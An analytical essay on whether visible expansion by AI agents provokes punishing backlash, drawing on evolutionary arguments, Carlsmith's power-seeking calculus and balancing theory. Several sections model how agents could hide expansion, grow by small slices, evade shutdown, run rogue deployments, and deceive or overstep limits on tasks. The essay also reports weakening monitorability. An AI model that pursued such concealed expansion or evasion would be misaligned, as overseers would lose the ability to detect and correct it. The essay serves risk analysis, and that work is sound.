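# Backlash, balancing and collective policing as penalties on expansionist AI agents

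## The claim that visible expansion does not pay

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a company's payment system. Some goals can be completed: an agent booking a flight is done once it has a ticket, and more computers would not help it. But an agent whose goal is to raise a firm's profit can always use another data centre.

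Profit of that sort is an *open-ended goal*, one that more resources always help to advance. A *bounded agent* has goals with a limit in amount, scope or time. The flight-booking agent is bounded because its goal is *satiable*, meaning that a finite amount of resources is enough to achieve it fully. An *expansionist agent* keeps acquiring resources or control, however much it already has. Open-ended goals give an agent a reason to expand, though it may still hold back if expansion looks dangerous.

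According to one argument for AI risk, competition favours expansionist agents because they end up with more money, computing power and copies than agents that stop when they have enough. The reply is that visible expansion provokes opposition. People may shut the agent down, sue its developer or pass new laws (*backlash*). Rivals may arm or ally against it because it is becoming dangerously strong (*balancing*, a term from international relations). Members of a group with shared rules may enforce them on one another (*collective policing*). If an expansionist agent loses more from these reactions than it gains by expanding, more restrained agents do better.

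Here, "does better" means having higher *fitness*, which is an agent's success, relative to others, at staying in service, being copied and receiving resources. The term applies to AI models, even though they have no offspring, because developers keep some models and retire others, run popular ones in thousands of copies, and build successors on what worked. Like wheat, an agent can spread without aiming to.

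Stopping an expansionist agent is usually a *public good*, a benefit that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they contributed to it. Suppose ten companies would each lose $3 million if a rival's agent kept growing, and any one of them could stop it with a $5 million lawsuit. Stopping it would save them $30 million in total, but a company that sued alone would spend $5 million to save itself $3 million. Each company therefore has a reason to *free-ride*, which means benefiting from another's lawsuit without contributing to it. If all ten try this, the agent keeps growing.

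### Selection and domestication

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection would favor expansionist AI agents. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, reconstructs his argument from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin laid down for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI development meets all three, since there are many systems, some do better than others, and developers retain and copy features of the successful ones. In nature this process mostly yields selfish creatures, with altruism confined to special cases such as kinship and reciprocity, and Hendrycks doubts that those cases will cover AI systems far more capable than people. So the agents that last should be those that protect themselves and accumulate resources.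 Nobody has to design a greedy agent for this to happen, and AI generations turn over much faster than biological ones.

Boudry and Friederich grant Lewontin's three conditions but reject the conclusion. The conditions do not specify who does the selecting, which they think matters most. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, and a dog that attacks people is often killed or never breeds. Variation, heredity and unequal reproduction are all present, yet the outcome is the opposite of selfishness. Domestication is usually defined by human control of reproduction, and by that definition AI systems were still domesticated when the two philosophers wrote. People decided which models to develop, release and withdraw, and GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild.

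Boudry and Friederich acknowledge limits to this reply. Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them for lethality, just as some breeders want vicious dogs. And if AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich would then expect the dangers that Hendrycks describes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the same side with fewer reservations, on the grounds that developers select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and even sycophantic, and that nothing in the selection or the training would induce a desire for power. That seems too strong, because an agent that acquires things for its owner is useful, and an owner who profits from the acquisitions will select for more of them.

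Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, draw a similar line in *Evolvable AI* (2026) between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments, but they are less reassured by it. Their main objection, quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), is that farmers select animals for traits like fur and milk, which leave the farmer in charge, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which is what lets humans keep control. Boudry answers that chess computers have grown vastly stronger without becoming harder to control. The analogy is poor by the standards of Boudry's own earlier paper, which describes a chess program's goal as myopic and circumscribed. That paper also says the program has no conception of what it is, whereas the agents at issue here would have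 one.

By July 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note in *Reply to Boudry* that both sides regard uncontrolled evolution of AI as a grave threat but disagree about how near it is. They add that this uncertainty is no excuse for delaying precautions.

### Five premises

An owner killing a dog that bites is a small example of the penalty argument. The penalty works because the owner sees the bite, can act, loses little by acting, acts before the dog has puppies, and so changes the next generation. With AI agents, each of these five conditions may depend on a different party, so the argument needs a separate premise for each.

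1. *Someone notices the expansion.* An agent that grows in secret escapes at this step.
2. *Someone responds.* Observers may see the growth and think it legitimate, or own shares in it.
3. *The responders accept the cost.* A developer that withdraws a model gives up its revenue, and everyone else has a reason to free-ride.
4. *The response is strong enough and early enough.* A court order that arrives after the agent has copied itself elsewhere may achieve nothing.
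5. *The loss changes which agents persist.* If a developer pays a fine and leaves the model running as before, the fine has done little to the model's fitness.

The fifth premise can also fail in a way that makes matters worse. Müller and colleagues, in a passage that Boudry quotes and accepts for feral systems, compare imperfect control of evolving AI to antibiotics, because control that isn't completely effective selects for the ability to evade it. A penalty that catches nine out of ten visibly expansionist agents changes which agents persist, but the survivors may be the ones that hide best and be no more restrained than the others. Boudry still expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent victory for either side. That forecast depends on defenders keeping pace, including "docile, well-aligned AIs" that hunt the feral ones.

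Penalties can work through deterrence or selection. Deterrence occurs when an agent foresees a shutdown and chooses to hold back, and the first four premises are enough for that if the agent believes them. Under selection, expansionist agents lose their resources or are taken out of service, and others replace them. Selection doesn't require foresight, so it can still work on agents that aren't deterred because they foresee nothing or misjudge the risk.

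### How likely must punishment be?

Let restraint yield *b*, expansion that nobody punishes *e*, and punished expansion *s*, with *e* the largest of the three and *s* the smallest. If *p* is the chance of effective punishment, an expansionist agent can expect

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *e*.

Expansion does worse than restraint when this sum is less than *b*, which rearranges to

*p* > (*e* − *b*) / (*e* − *s*).

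The top of the fraction is what a successful grab adds to restraint, and the bottom is what punishment takes away from a grab.

If *b* = 10, *e* = 30 and *s* = 0, the threshold is 20/30, or two thirds. In a quite vigilant world, the chance that someone notices the expansion might be 0.9, the chance that someone then takes on the burden of responding 0.8, and the chance that the response succeeds 0.9. Although each chance is high, their product is 0.648, just under the threshold, so expansion yields 0.352 × 30 = 10.56, against 10 for restraint. If the three chances were equal, each would have to exceed about 0.87 for their product to exceed two thirds.

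An edge of 0.56 matters little in a single decision, but selection compounds it. If payoffs translate into copies, and each penalty falls on a single copy rather than withdrawing the whole model, an expansionist type that starts out equal in number to a restrained one outnumbers it two to one after 13 rounds.

Any argument that multiplies several chances tends to end with a low number, so it is fair to ask whether the example is rigged against the penalty. Partly, yes. The links may move together, since an alarmed public both watches more closely and acts more readily, and in that case the conditional chances of response and success should be higher than a calm observer would guess. The payoffs also matter as much as the chances do:

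| Case | *b* | *e* | *s* | Punishment must be likelier than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting example | 10 | 30 | 0 | 67% |
| Harsher penalty | 10 | 30 | −10 | 50% |
| Restraint pays better | 20 | 30 | 0 | 33% |
| Bigger prize | 10 | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Late penalty, agent keeps 12 | 10 | 30 | 12 | no chance is high enough |

With the harsher penalty, the same probability of 0.648 leaves expansion worth about 4, against 10 for restraint. Raising the reward for restraint helps even more. The threshold rises towards certainty as the prize grows. The last row drops the assumption that *s* is below *b*. If a late response leaves the agent with more than restraint would have earned, expansion is the better choice even when punishment is certain. Speed therefore affects both the chance that a response succeeds and how much the agent keeps.

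A single *p* also leaves out how the risk of punishment varies from one grab to another. An agent that can judge its chances will pass up the risky grabs and take the safe ones, so a high average rate of punishment across all possible grabs may not protect anyone from the ones agents actually attempt.

### What an agent stands to win and lose

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked out a similar calculation for the extreme case of an AI deciding whether to try to take over the world. It also applies to milder forms of power-seeking, such as resisting shutdown or seizing resources. Once an AI can plan and cares about results over a long enough period, its choice depends on five factors: how satisfied it is with the best option that avoids takeover, how much it values the outcome of a successful takeover, how averse it is to what it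 would have to do along the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

These factors correspond closely to the terms of the inequality. Satisfaction is *b*, the value of success minus the aversion to the means is *e*, the outcome of failure is *s*, and the chance of success is 1 − *p*. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith illustrates the trade-off with an employee who could hack the payment system and steal $10 million, with even odds of getting away with it. Whether the theft is rational for her depends on how much she likes her job, what the money would be worth to her on the run, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. An employer can influence any of these factors, and an AI developer can influence their equivalents in an AI by shaping its motives or its options.

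Carlsmith's main point is that the classic argument for expecting AI takeover tends to skip this calculation. It assumes an AI so capable that it could win very easily and by many routes. The risk of failure then hardly matters, and the AI can probably find some route that its scruples permit, so even a slight preference for the world after takeover is enough for it to choose takeover. Carlsmith's example is an AI that wants to make one paperclip and conquers the planet to be extra sure that the paperclip exists. If the AI was already 99.9% sure, conquest could add at most 0.1 percentage points, so a risk of more than one in a thousand of losing the paperclip in the attempt would make not attempting it the better plan. Small penalties can deter an agent that has little to gain, although it is disputed whether agents with satiable goals have reason to resist shutdown.

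The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, commenting on the framework, went further and argued that violent takeover may be a bad choice even for an AI that shares none of our values. Such an AI could sell its labour, grow rich within the law and buy a "gargantuan number of paperclips". War is expensive and wasteful by comparison. It gives everyone whose goals are threatened a motive to fight back, including other AIs that don't care about humans, and the loser may be shut down. Barnett also expects future conflicts to be fought between mixed coalitions of humans and AIs. In the terms used above, his argument is that *b* is high, *s* is low and *p* is substantial.

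Two other comments in the same discussion challenge this argument. One commenter, replying to Carlsmith, expected a misaligned AI to put almost no value on the best peaceful option, because its values would barely overlap with ours. That would be a serious problem for Barnett's argument too. If *b* and *s* are both zero, the threshold is 100%, and an agent with nothing to lose will gamble at any odds. Another commenter, replying to Barnett, argued that expansion can be both harmful and legal. The commenter's example was AIs that bribe politicians to legalise factories whose waste heat boils the oceans. Barnett called that both violent and unlawful, and the commenter then replaced the bribes with lawful lobbying. Barnett had already conceded that the argument does not address a lawful, peaceful handover of control. The concession matters here because lawful growth is the kind least likely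 to provoke a response, however visible it is.

Barnett's strongest evidence is that people with different values already live side by side and rarely try to conquer one another. But people are roughly equal in strength, so this is weaker evidence of how an agent far stronger than its neighbours would behave.

### Agents that need not fear a coalition

The penalty argument's sharpest critics worry about that case. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how an AI much smarter than humans would handle opposition. It would avoid any sign that might prompt a shutdown while it placed copies of itself out of reach and built and defended its own supply chains. It would expand openly only after that. By the time the expansion is visible, *p* is close to zero. The fear of punishment delays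 this agent's open expansion but doesn't prevent it.

The page raises two further difficulties. A young AI that expects rivals to appear may have to act before it is ready, so the prospect of opposition can make a grab happen sooner. And a balance among several superintelligences might protect its members without helping humans, because a coalition that has already divided the available resources would not want to divide them again with newcomers. All of this reasoning is about a hypothetical agent, and it assumes overwhelming ability, which Carlsmith identifies as the key assumption.

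Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent could take over on its own if progress is very fast, but far from certain. Such an agent would arrive in a world that already has many slightly weaker AIs, some of them working on security and oversight, and rival developers would have systems close behind. Carlsmith's hope of avoiding a single dominant AI "rests crucially" on those other AIs. But humans who depend on some powerful AIs to restrain others are still in danger if the AIs join forces, or if each separately stops taking instructions.

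### From useful power to pursued power

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), questions whether AI agents would attempt any of this. Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate. *Goal Realization* says that power would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals. *Goal Pursuit* says that a wide range of agents are likely to seek power. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* says that they are likely to seek so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for AI catastrophe needs the third claim, but Thorstad holds that its supporters mostly prove the first. For example, money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad has other values that weigh against it.

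On this account, formal results do not close the gap. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), considers every way of reassigning an agent's possible rewards among the states of its environment. Under most reassignments, the agent does better with options that keep more future states open, and does badly with shutdown, which leaves only one. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on a reshuffled version of them. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her is not close to being a robber just because swapping the two values would make them one. The values that matter are those that training tends to produce, and the theorem does not model training.

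Thorstad also replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If the network is big enough, the same counting argument implies that most agents would tend to enter it. It is more plausible that counting states is a poor guide to behaviour than that adding Dreamland would be an easy way to make agents safe.

There is less evidence about what training does produce. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused on moral grounds. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about how an agent would act with tools, a deadline and a chance to grab something.

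Thorstad's criticism has less force against the selection argument, which does not need the claim that most agents seek power. The argument needs only a few expansionist agents at the start, provided that their type has higher fitness. Whether it does depends on the payoffs and penalties of expansion. Thorstad's demand about degree still applies, because spreading 5% faster than rival types does not by itself disempower anyone.

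Carlsmith took up this longer-run worry in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* Carlsmith doubts the hopeful view that agents with good values suffer no lasting disadvantage because they can copy any strategy their rivals use and use the gains for better ends. The talk's central example is an agent with a "locust-like" value system, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wanted the galaxy for something else, even making paperclips, would refuse to copy that strategy.

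Ordinary rivals in a wasteful race can agree to slow down, because all would gain. The locust-like agent has no interest in such a deal, because it values consumption itself. A threat of shutdown could still work, since shutdown would end its growth, but someone has to be strong enough to carry it out, and this agent likes building the weapons that everyone else finds a burden. How much this matters depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence mostly wins in space at about 80%, while Carlsmith was surprised at how confident people are about such things.

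Carlsmith tentatively concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least against values like these. Possible measures include bans on creating such agents and enforced limits on growth or military power. In the talk, he calls these measures "scary stuff". An authority able to enforce them everywhere could become a tyranny or halt learning and experiment.

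## When expansion is visible and when it is hidden

Expansion can only be penalized if someone notices it. It is *conspicuous* when the people who could respond can establish three facts in time to act: that resources or control have changed hands, which agent now holds them, and that this agent intends to keep expanding. The third is the hardest to establish because it concerns the future. An agent that takes the 50 servers it needs to finish a task looks, at first, just like one that will go on to take 5,000.

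Suppose an agent seizes servers from a hospital. The hospital soon knows it has lost them but may not know who took them, since human criminals break into computers too. Even if investigators trace the seizure to the agent, they still have to work out whether it took the servers for one job or as a first step toward taking more.

If the agent buys the servers instead, contracts and invoices record both the transfer and the buyer. But a bounded agent working for a growing firm would leave the same records. They omit only the agent's intention, which is what would make the purchase alarming.

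Influence is harder to trace. An agent might do small favours for thousands of officials, editors and engineers, such as drafting a speech for one and fixing a bug for another. Each person sees only one favour, and little is transferred until the agent asks for something in return.

Many copies of an agent can also stay under a limit that applies to each copy. If the limit is 100 servers, 500 copies with 99 servers each hold 49,500 in total without breaking it. This is conspicuous only if observers add up the holdings, which they should do only if the copies work towards a common goal.

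### What a penalty on visible expansion selects for

Imagine a developer that runs 100 agents, of which 60 are restrained, 30 expand openly and 10 expand in secret. After complaints, it shuts down the 30 open expansionists and replaces them with copies of whichever remaining agents earned the most. If the secret expansionists earned more than the restrained agents, all 30 copies are of secret expansionists. The developer now has 60 restrained agents and 40 secret expansionists. It has as many expansionists as before, but the complaints have stopped. An open expansionist that foresaw the penalty could also avoid it by expanding in secret.

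Two other kinds of expansion can survive such a penalty even when the resources are visible. Gradual expansion proceeds in steps too small to be worth opposing, and publicly justified expansion gives observers a reason to think the steps are harmless.

Gradual expansion is known as *salami tactics*. Mátyás Rákosi, a Hungarian Communist leader, claimed in the 1940s to have beaten rivals by getting them to abandon parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". The economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War: either superpower could begin an intrusion "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and gradually enlarge it. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on international security that quotes both men, treats each slice as a *fait accompli*, a change one side makes without the other's consent, which the other must then accept or try to reverse.

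A rival facing salami tactics should accept a slice if reversing it would cost more than the present and future losses the reversal would prevent. If a slice is worth $2 million and reversing it costs $5 million, acceptance looks sensible. But if reversing it would also prevent nine more slices of the same value, the rival would save $20 million, and the first slice is worth fighting over. The article's formal model implies that salami tactics are most attractive when retaliation is expensive, the change is hard to undo, taking the slice costs little, and the expansionist expects further slices but the rival does not fear them. An agent that asks its operator for one more permission every week could fit this description without having a plan. Each request is reasonable, and withdrawing a permission later would disrupt work that depends on it.

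Faits accomplis are common between states. According to research by Dan Altman cited in *Salami Tactics*, states since the First World War have been about nine times as likely to gain territory by fait accompli as by coercive threat. That figure doesn't show how often one such gain led to another.

An expansionist using salami tactics must also go slowly, because frequent or brazen moves reveal the larger aim. One of the article's two case studies is Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine. In February 2022, after the article appeared, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Western governments imposed far heavier sanctions than they had over Crimea in 2014.

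Letting early encroachments pass makes later ones harder to resist. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book, Schelling imagines the United States letting the Soviet Union have California and then attacking in full force when it reaches for Texas. The Soviets "could sue for breach of promise", Schelling jokes, because the Americans had virtually told them they could have Texas too. An operator who has granted an agent thirty permissions is in a similar position when the agent asks for another.

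### Expansion with a justification

*When Right Makes Might* (Goddard, 2018) argues that even open conquest may not reveal what a state wants. When Prussia went to war with Denmark in 1864 over the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein, other powers could see the war as support for a ruler's rightful claim, a defence of German speakers or a first step towards dominating Europe. Bismarck, Prussia's leader, said that the invasion upheld existing treaties, and the other great powers let Prussia grow.

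On Goddard's account, a justification of this kind does three things. It appeals to accepted rules, which suggests that the expansionist will stop at the limits those rules set. It also makes it harder for opponents who have championed the same rules to object. When Hitler invoked national self-determination, for example, British opponents of appeasement struggled to make their case. And if a country sees the rules as part of its identity, opposing the expansion would feel like betraying that identity. An AI developer might likewise say that its agent needs ever more computing power to defend the public against dangerous AI. Governments that had called for such defences would find it awkward to refuse.

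Goddard adds that justifications restrain the states that offer them. A government that has promised its public that it will respect the treaties will have trouble rallying that public for a war of conquest later, and it may lose its more radical allies. This part of the argument applies poorly to AI agents, which can grow without rallying anyone. It fits their developers better, because they need to keep their staff, customers and investors.

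Goddard's evidence is four historical case studies, which leave some doubt about whether the justifications changed minds or merely gave an excuse to governments that didn't want to fight. Justifications can also fail, as when few states believed Putin's appeal to self-determination over Ukraine in 2014.

An expansionist that has failed to persuade its opponents can still divide them. *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (Crawford 2011) describes *wedge strategies*, in which a state makes concessions to some of its potential enemies so that they stay out of a hostile alliance or leave it. Germany did this in 1939 by accommodating the Soviet Union. The developer of an expansionist agent could offer one government cheap access, or one rival a share of the profits. Defenders can use wedge strategies too, but these don't always work. Britain tried to win over Italy in the late 1930s, but Italy entered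 the war on Germany's side in 1940.

### How a restrained agent can prove it

If expansionist agents can pass for restrained ones, the restrained ones fall under suspicion too. To clear themselves, they need a *costly signal*, an action that an expansionist would lose too much by imitating. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make their threats and commitments believable. They can *sink costs* by spending resources up front, for example by mobilising troops, or *tie their hands* by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, usually because their own public would punish them. Leaders in Fearon's model do better on average by tying their hands, but this creates a greater risk of war.

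Whether expansion is visible or hidden matters even more for promises of restraint. If a developer spends $10 million advertising its agent's modesty, the spending proves little, because the developer of an expansionist agent expects larger profits and can afford the same campaign. A $10 million deposit that the developer forfeits if its agent outgrows an agreed size is better evidence, because a developer that expects to break the promise expects to lose the money. But the developer loses the deposit only if someone notices the breach, so a developer whose agent hides its growth well could safely make the same offer.

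*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) uses a formal model to show that reassurance can work if trustworthy parties are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tests a version of the model in which two players choose twice whether to cooperate, without knowing each other's type. Benign players like mutual cooperation best, while hostile players would rather exploit someone who cooperates.

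What a player can learn from the first round depends on the stakes in that round. If the stakes are very low, hostile players cooperate too, because the trust they gain will be worth more in the second round. If the stakes are very high, benign players are afraid to cooperate. At some level in between, only benign players cooperate, so they can recognise each other.

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, play the game for money. The first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second-round stakes to twice as much. As the theory predicts, benign pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were middling. At the lowest first-round stakes, benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative first moves, not much more than their share of the players, which was about half. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85%. But cooperative first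 moves reassured people much less than the theory predicts. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, benign pairs ended up in conflict 60% to 80% of the time, even at middling stakes.

If an AI agent has little to gain from expanding in a test, its good behavior there is very weak evidence that it isn't expansionist. A more informative test would have to offer something an expansionist agent really wants, and few developers would want to take that risk.

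Observers may also overlook a real sacrifice. Goddard notes that the United States seemed to ignore significant cuts in Soviet forces under Khrushchev while reacting strongly to revolutionary pronouncements.

### The price of hiding

To keep its expansion hidden, an agent has to pass up large or sudden gains and put effort into concealment. A penalty can therefore reduce expansion even when agents evade it.

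The size of this effect depends on how much growth the agent gives up and how likely observers are to catch it anyway. As in the earlier example, let restraint yield 10, unpunished open expansion 30 and punished expansion 0. The most an agent can add by expanding is then 20. If observers punish open expansion nine times out of ten, it yields only 3 on average, so the agent will either hide or hold back. Let *k* be the share of the extra 20 that it can still get while hiding, and *q* the chance that observers catch and punish it. Hiding beats restraint if

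(1 − *q*) × (10 + 20*k*) > 10.

| Share of growth kept while hiding (*k*) | Chance of punishment (*q*) | Expected payoff from hiding | Better choice | Average extra resources kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 20% | 22.4 | Hide | 14.4 |
| 50% | 20% | 16 | Hide | 8 |
| 50% | 60% | 8 | Hold back | 0 |
| 10% | 20% | 9.6 | Hold back | 0 |

Without any penalty, the agent would expand openly and gain the full 20. In the first row it keeps 14.4 of that, so the penalty has mostly led it to hide its expansion. In the second row observers still miss the agent four times out of five, yet expansion falls by 60%. In the last two rows the agent does best not to expand. Punishing open expansion every time, instead of nine times out of ten, would change nothing in the table, because the agent already avoids expanding openly. Better detection would help, and so would a harsher penalty for hidden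 expansion, such as withdrawing every copy of a model when observers catch one.

Slower growth matters more when growth compounds. An agent that grows openly by 20% a month is about nine times its original size after a year. One that grows secretly by 5% a month hasn't doubled by then, and takes nearly four years to grow ninefold. If observers have a 2% chance of discovering it each month, there is about a 60% chance that they will discover it before then. But the delay protects people only if they use it to improve their defences, and an agent may become too strong to stop before it has grown ninefold.

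The best evidence on how well current agents can hide comes from the first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. The report covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the findings, agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. The agents were much better at engineering than at stealth, and they could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

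In the table's terms, these agents could hide only while they stayed small. METR's finding is only partly reassuring, because it depends on the company already investigating, and a small deployment may give nobody a reason to start. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. However, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

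In October 2026, after incidents including the July intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) still judged AI systems relatively bad at concealment because they had left plenty of evidence behind. That may not last. METR had thought monitoring was likely to work because the most advanced models reasoned through hard tasks in ordinary language, which a monitor can read. By December, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute. If they keep weakening, agents will be able to grow faster in secret with less risk, as in the first row of the table.

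## Why threatened states balance late or leave it to others

An agent that expands openly loses nothing unless someone opposes it. States have long faced a similar problem with rising powers. A rising power tends to threaten several neighbours at once, but no world government organises their defence, and each would rather the others did the fighting.

### Power and threat

Kenneth Waltz gave the theory of balancing its best-known modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). The political scientist John Mearsheimer, in *Reckless States and Realism*, traces it to two assumptions, that states live in *anarchy*, meaning they have no government above them, and that their main aim is to survive. If one state becomes much stronger than the rest, it could conquer them, and no higher authority would protect them. They therefore build up their own forces or ally with one another. States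 that fail to do this suffer for it, and others learn from their example. Waltz's theory relies on selection, as does the argument for expansionist AI agents, but in his theory selection favours states that resist expansion.

Waltz wanted to explain why balances of power keep forming, not to predict what any one state will do. Mearsheimer concludes that the theory better explains how the world should work than how it has worked so far. The penalty argument needs more than the eventual return of a balance. If a coalition forms only after three countries have fallen, the balance has returned, as Waltz expected, but too late to protect those countries.

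Stephen Walt revised the theory in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), arguing that states balance against the most threatening state, which may not be the most powerful one. The threat a state poses depends on its *aggregate power* (its total resources, such as population, industry and armed forces), its *proximity*, its *offensive capability* and its *perceived intentions*. This helps explain why most rich countries sided with the United States in the Cold War, although it was stronger than the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was closer to many of them, had an army suited to invading them and seemed more likely to try.

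An expansionist AI agent would trigger some of these components more than others. Its aggregate power is the money, computing power and copies it controls. These are tiny at first compared with a government's resources, and observers may later attribute them to the developer. Defense Priorities, an American foreign-policy think tank, notes that a state's ability to project power falls with distance, and so does the threat that others perceive. An AI agent can reach any connected computer, so it is near everyone, but few people would feel that proximity as they would feel an army at the border. Skill at breaking into computers is an offensive capability that alarms people once a test or an attack reveals it. A break-in also gives a strong hint about the agent's intentions.

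Suppose one agent hacks into a hospital to take 50 servers while another lawfully buys half the world's data centres. If Walt is right, the hacker will provoke the stronger reaction, even if the buyer is the greater danger.

### Bandwagoning, buck-passing, chain-ganging and underbalancing

A state can also *bandwagon*, or side with the stronger or rising party. Italy did this when it joined the war on Germany's side in June 1940, with France already close to defeat. Walt studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found bandwagoning much rarer than balancing. Bandwagoning was most tempting for weak states with a threatening neighbour and no ally within reach.

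*Buck-passing* means leaving another threatened party to oppose a threat. In 1939 Stalin signed a pact with Hitler and expected France and Britain to wear Germany down. Unlike a bandwagoner, who sides with the rising power, a buck-passer wants someone to stop it. Real cases can mix the two, as this pact did by also giving Stalin a share of Poland.

*Chain-ganging* is the opposite problem to buck-passing. It produces too much opposition, because states depend so heavily on their allies that one of them can drag the others into a war. Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia in 1914 because losing its main ally would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. Russia and France depended on each other in much the same way, and a local dispute became a world war.

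*Underbalancing* is responding to a real threat too late, too weakly or not at all. Brazil and Argentina were far larger than Paraguay but did little about its growing army, and in the 1860s Paraguay was able to fight them both for years. The term covers any such shortfall, whatever its cause. Buck-passing leads to underbalancing only if the other party also stands aside or fails.

### When passing the buck looks safe

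Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) expects threatened states to prefer buck-passing, or leaving another state to confront the aggressor, to balancing when they can. A state that stays out avoids the expense of fighting, keeps its army intact while its rivals exhaust each other, and can deal with other threats in the meantime. Buck-passing is harder for states that share a border with the aggressor, or when the aggressor is so strong that no single opponent could contain it. It is also risky, because the state left to fight may lose and the aggressor may come out stronger.

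A direct attack is the closest equivalent to a shared border for an AI agent. A company whose servers an agent has seized can't ignore it as easily as a company that has only read about it. The condition about strength is less comforting, because it means buck-passing stops when the agent is already very strong and opposition is least likely to work.

Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, try to predict when states will pass the buck and when they will chain themselves to allies. Waltz's theory allowed for both mistakes but did not predict which one states would make. Christensen and Snyder argue that the choice depends on whether leaders think attackers or defenders have the advantage. If conquest looks quick and easy, a state that waits may find its ally already beaten, so it commits itself at once. If conquest looks slow and bloody, it can wait, because its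 ally will probably hold and even a victorious aggressor will be weakened.

Russia's choices before the two world wars illustrate the difference. In 1910 Russian staff officers resisted French requests for a joint offensive at the start of a war because they wanted time to mobilise fully. Within a few years they feared that Germany would knock France out quickly and then turn on Russia alone. In August 1914 Russia attacked before it was ready, and the Germans destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. At the end of 1939 the Soviet Union was in a similar position, with Germany likely to attack France first. But Stalin stood aside because he believed that France could hold out for a long time. When France collapsed in 1940, he asked his colleagues if the French could not have put up any resistance at all.

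Christensen and Snyder reject the simpler idea that states act when they expect to be the next victim and otherwise pass the buck. Russia, for example, expected France to be attacked first in 1914 but still joined the war. They also stress that leaders misjudged the military situation before both world wars. In 1914 almost everyone believed in attack, although defenders had the advantage. By the late 1930s attackers were much stronger, but people who remembered the trenches trusted in defence.

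If the same pattern holds for AI, opposition will depend less on how dangerous an agent is than on how fast people think it could win. A government can wait if it trusts AI companies to contain a runaway agent. If it fears losing control over a weekend, it has to act early, and it may respond harshly even to a bounded agent that only sought 50 servers to finish a job.

### Divisions at home

Leaders who want to oppose a threat still need money and soldiers from their own society. Schweller, in *Unanswered Threats*, a 2004 article that became a 2006 book, argues that states often underbalance because they are too divided to get them. As Herrington (2012) explains in a review of the book, Schweller points to four domestic conditions:

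- *Elite consensus*: leaders agree that the threat is real and on what to do about it.
- *Elite cohesion*: parties, religious factions or government departments do not split the leadership into hostile camps. Where they do, some leaders may even work with the enemy to beat their rivals at home.
- *Social cohesion*: the public sees itself as one group and will make sacrifices to defend it.
- *Regime vulnerability*: this one works the other way round, since a government that fears revolution or lacks public support will hesitate to raise taxes and armies.

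The conditions among elites mainly affect whether a state is willing to balance, and the other two affect whether it is able to.

France before the First World War is Schweller's most useful case, because its behaviour changed while its main rival stayed the same. From 1877 to 1898 it did little to balance against Germany. Republicans and opponents of the Catholic Church resisted spending on the army, which they feared would help royalists and the Church regain power. After 1898 the royalists and the Church lost influence, the economy grew rapidly and France armed more effectively. Growth alone would have made rearming easier, so the case isn't a clean test. Christensen and Snyder give another reason for the later part of the change: after a 1911 crisis over Morocco, French leaders thought war with Germany was almost inevitable.

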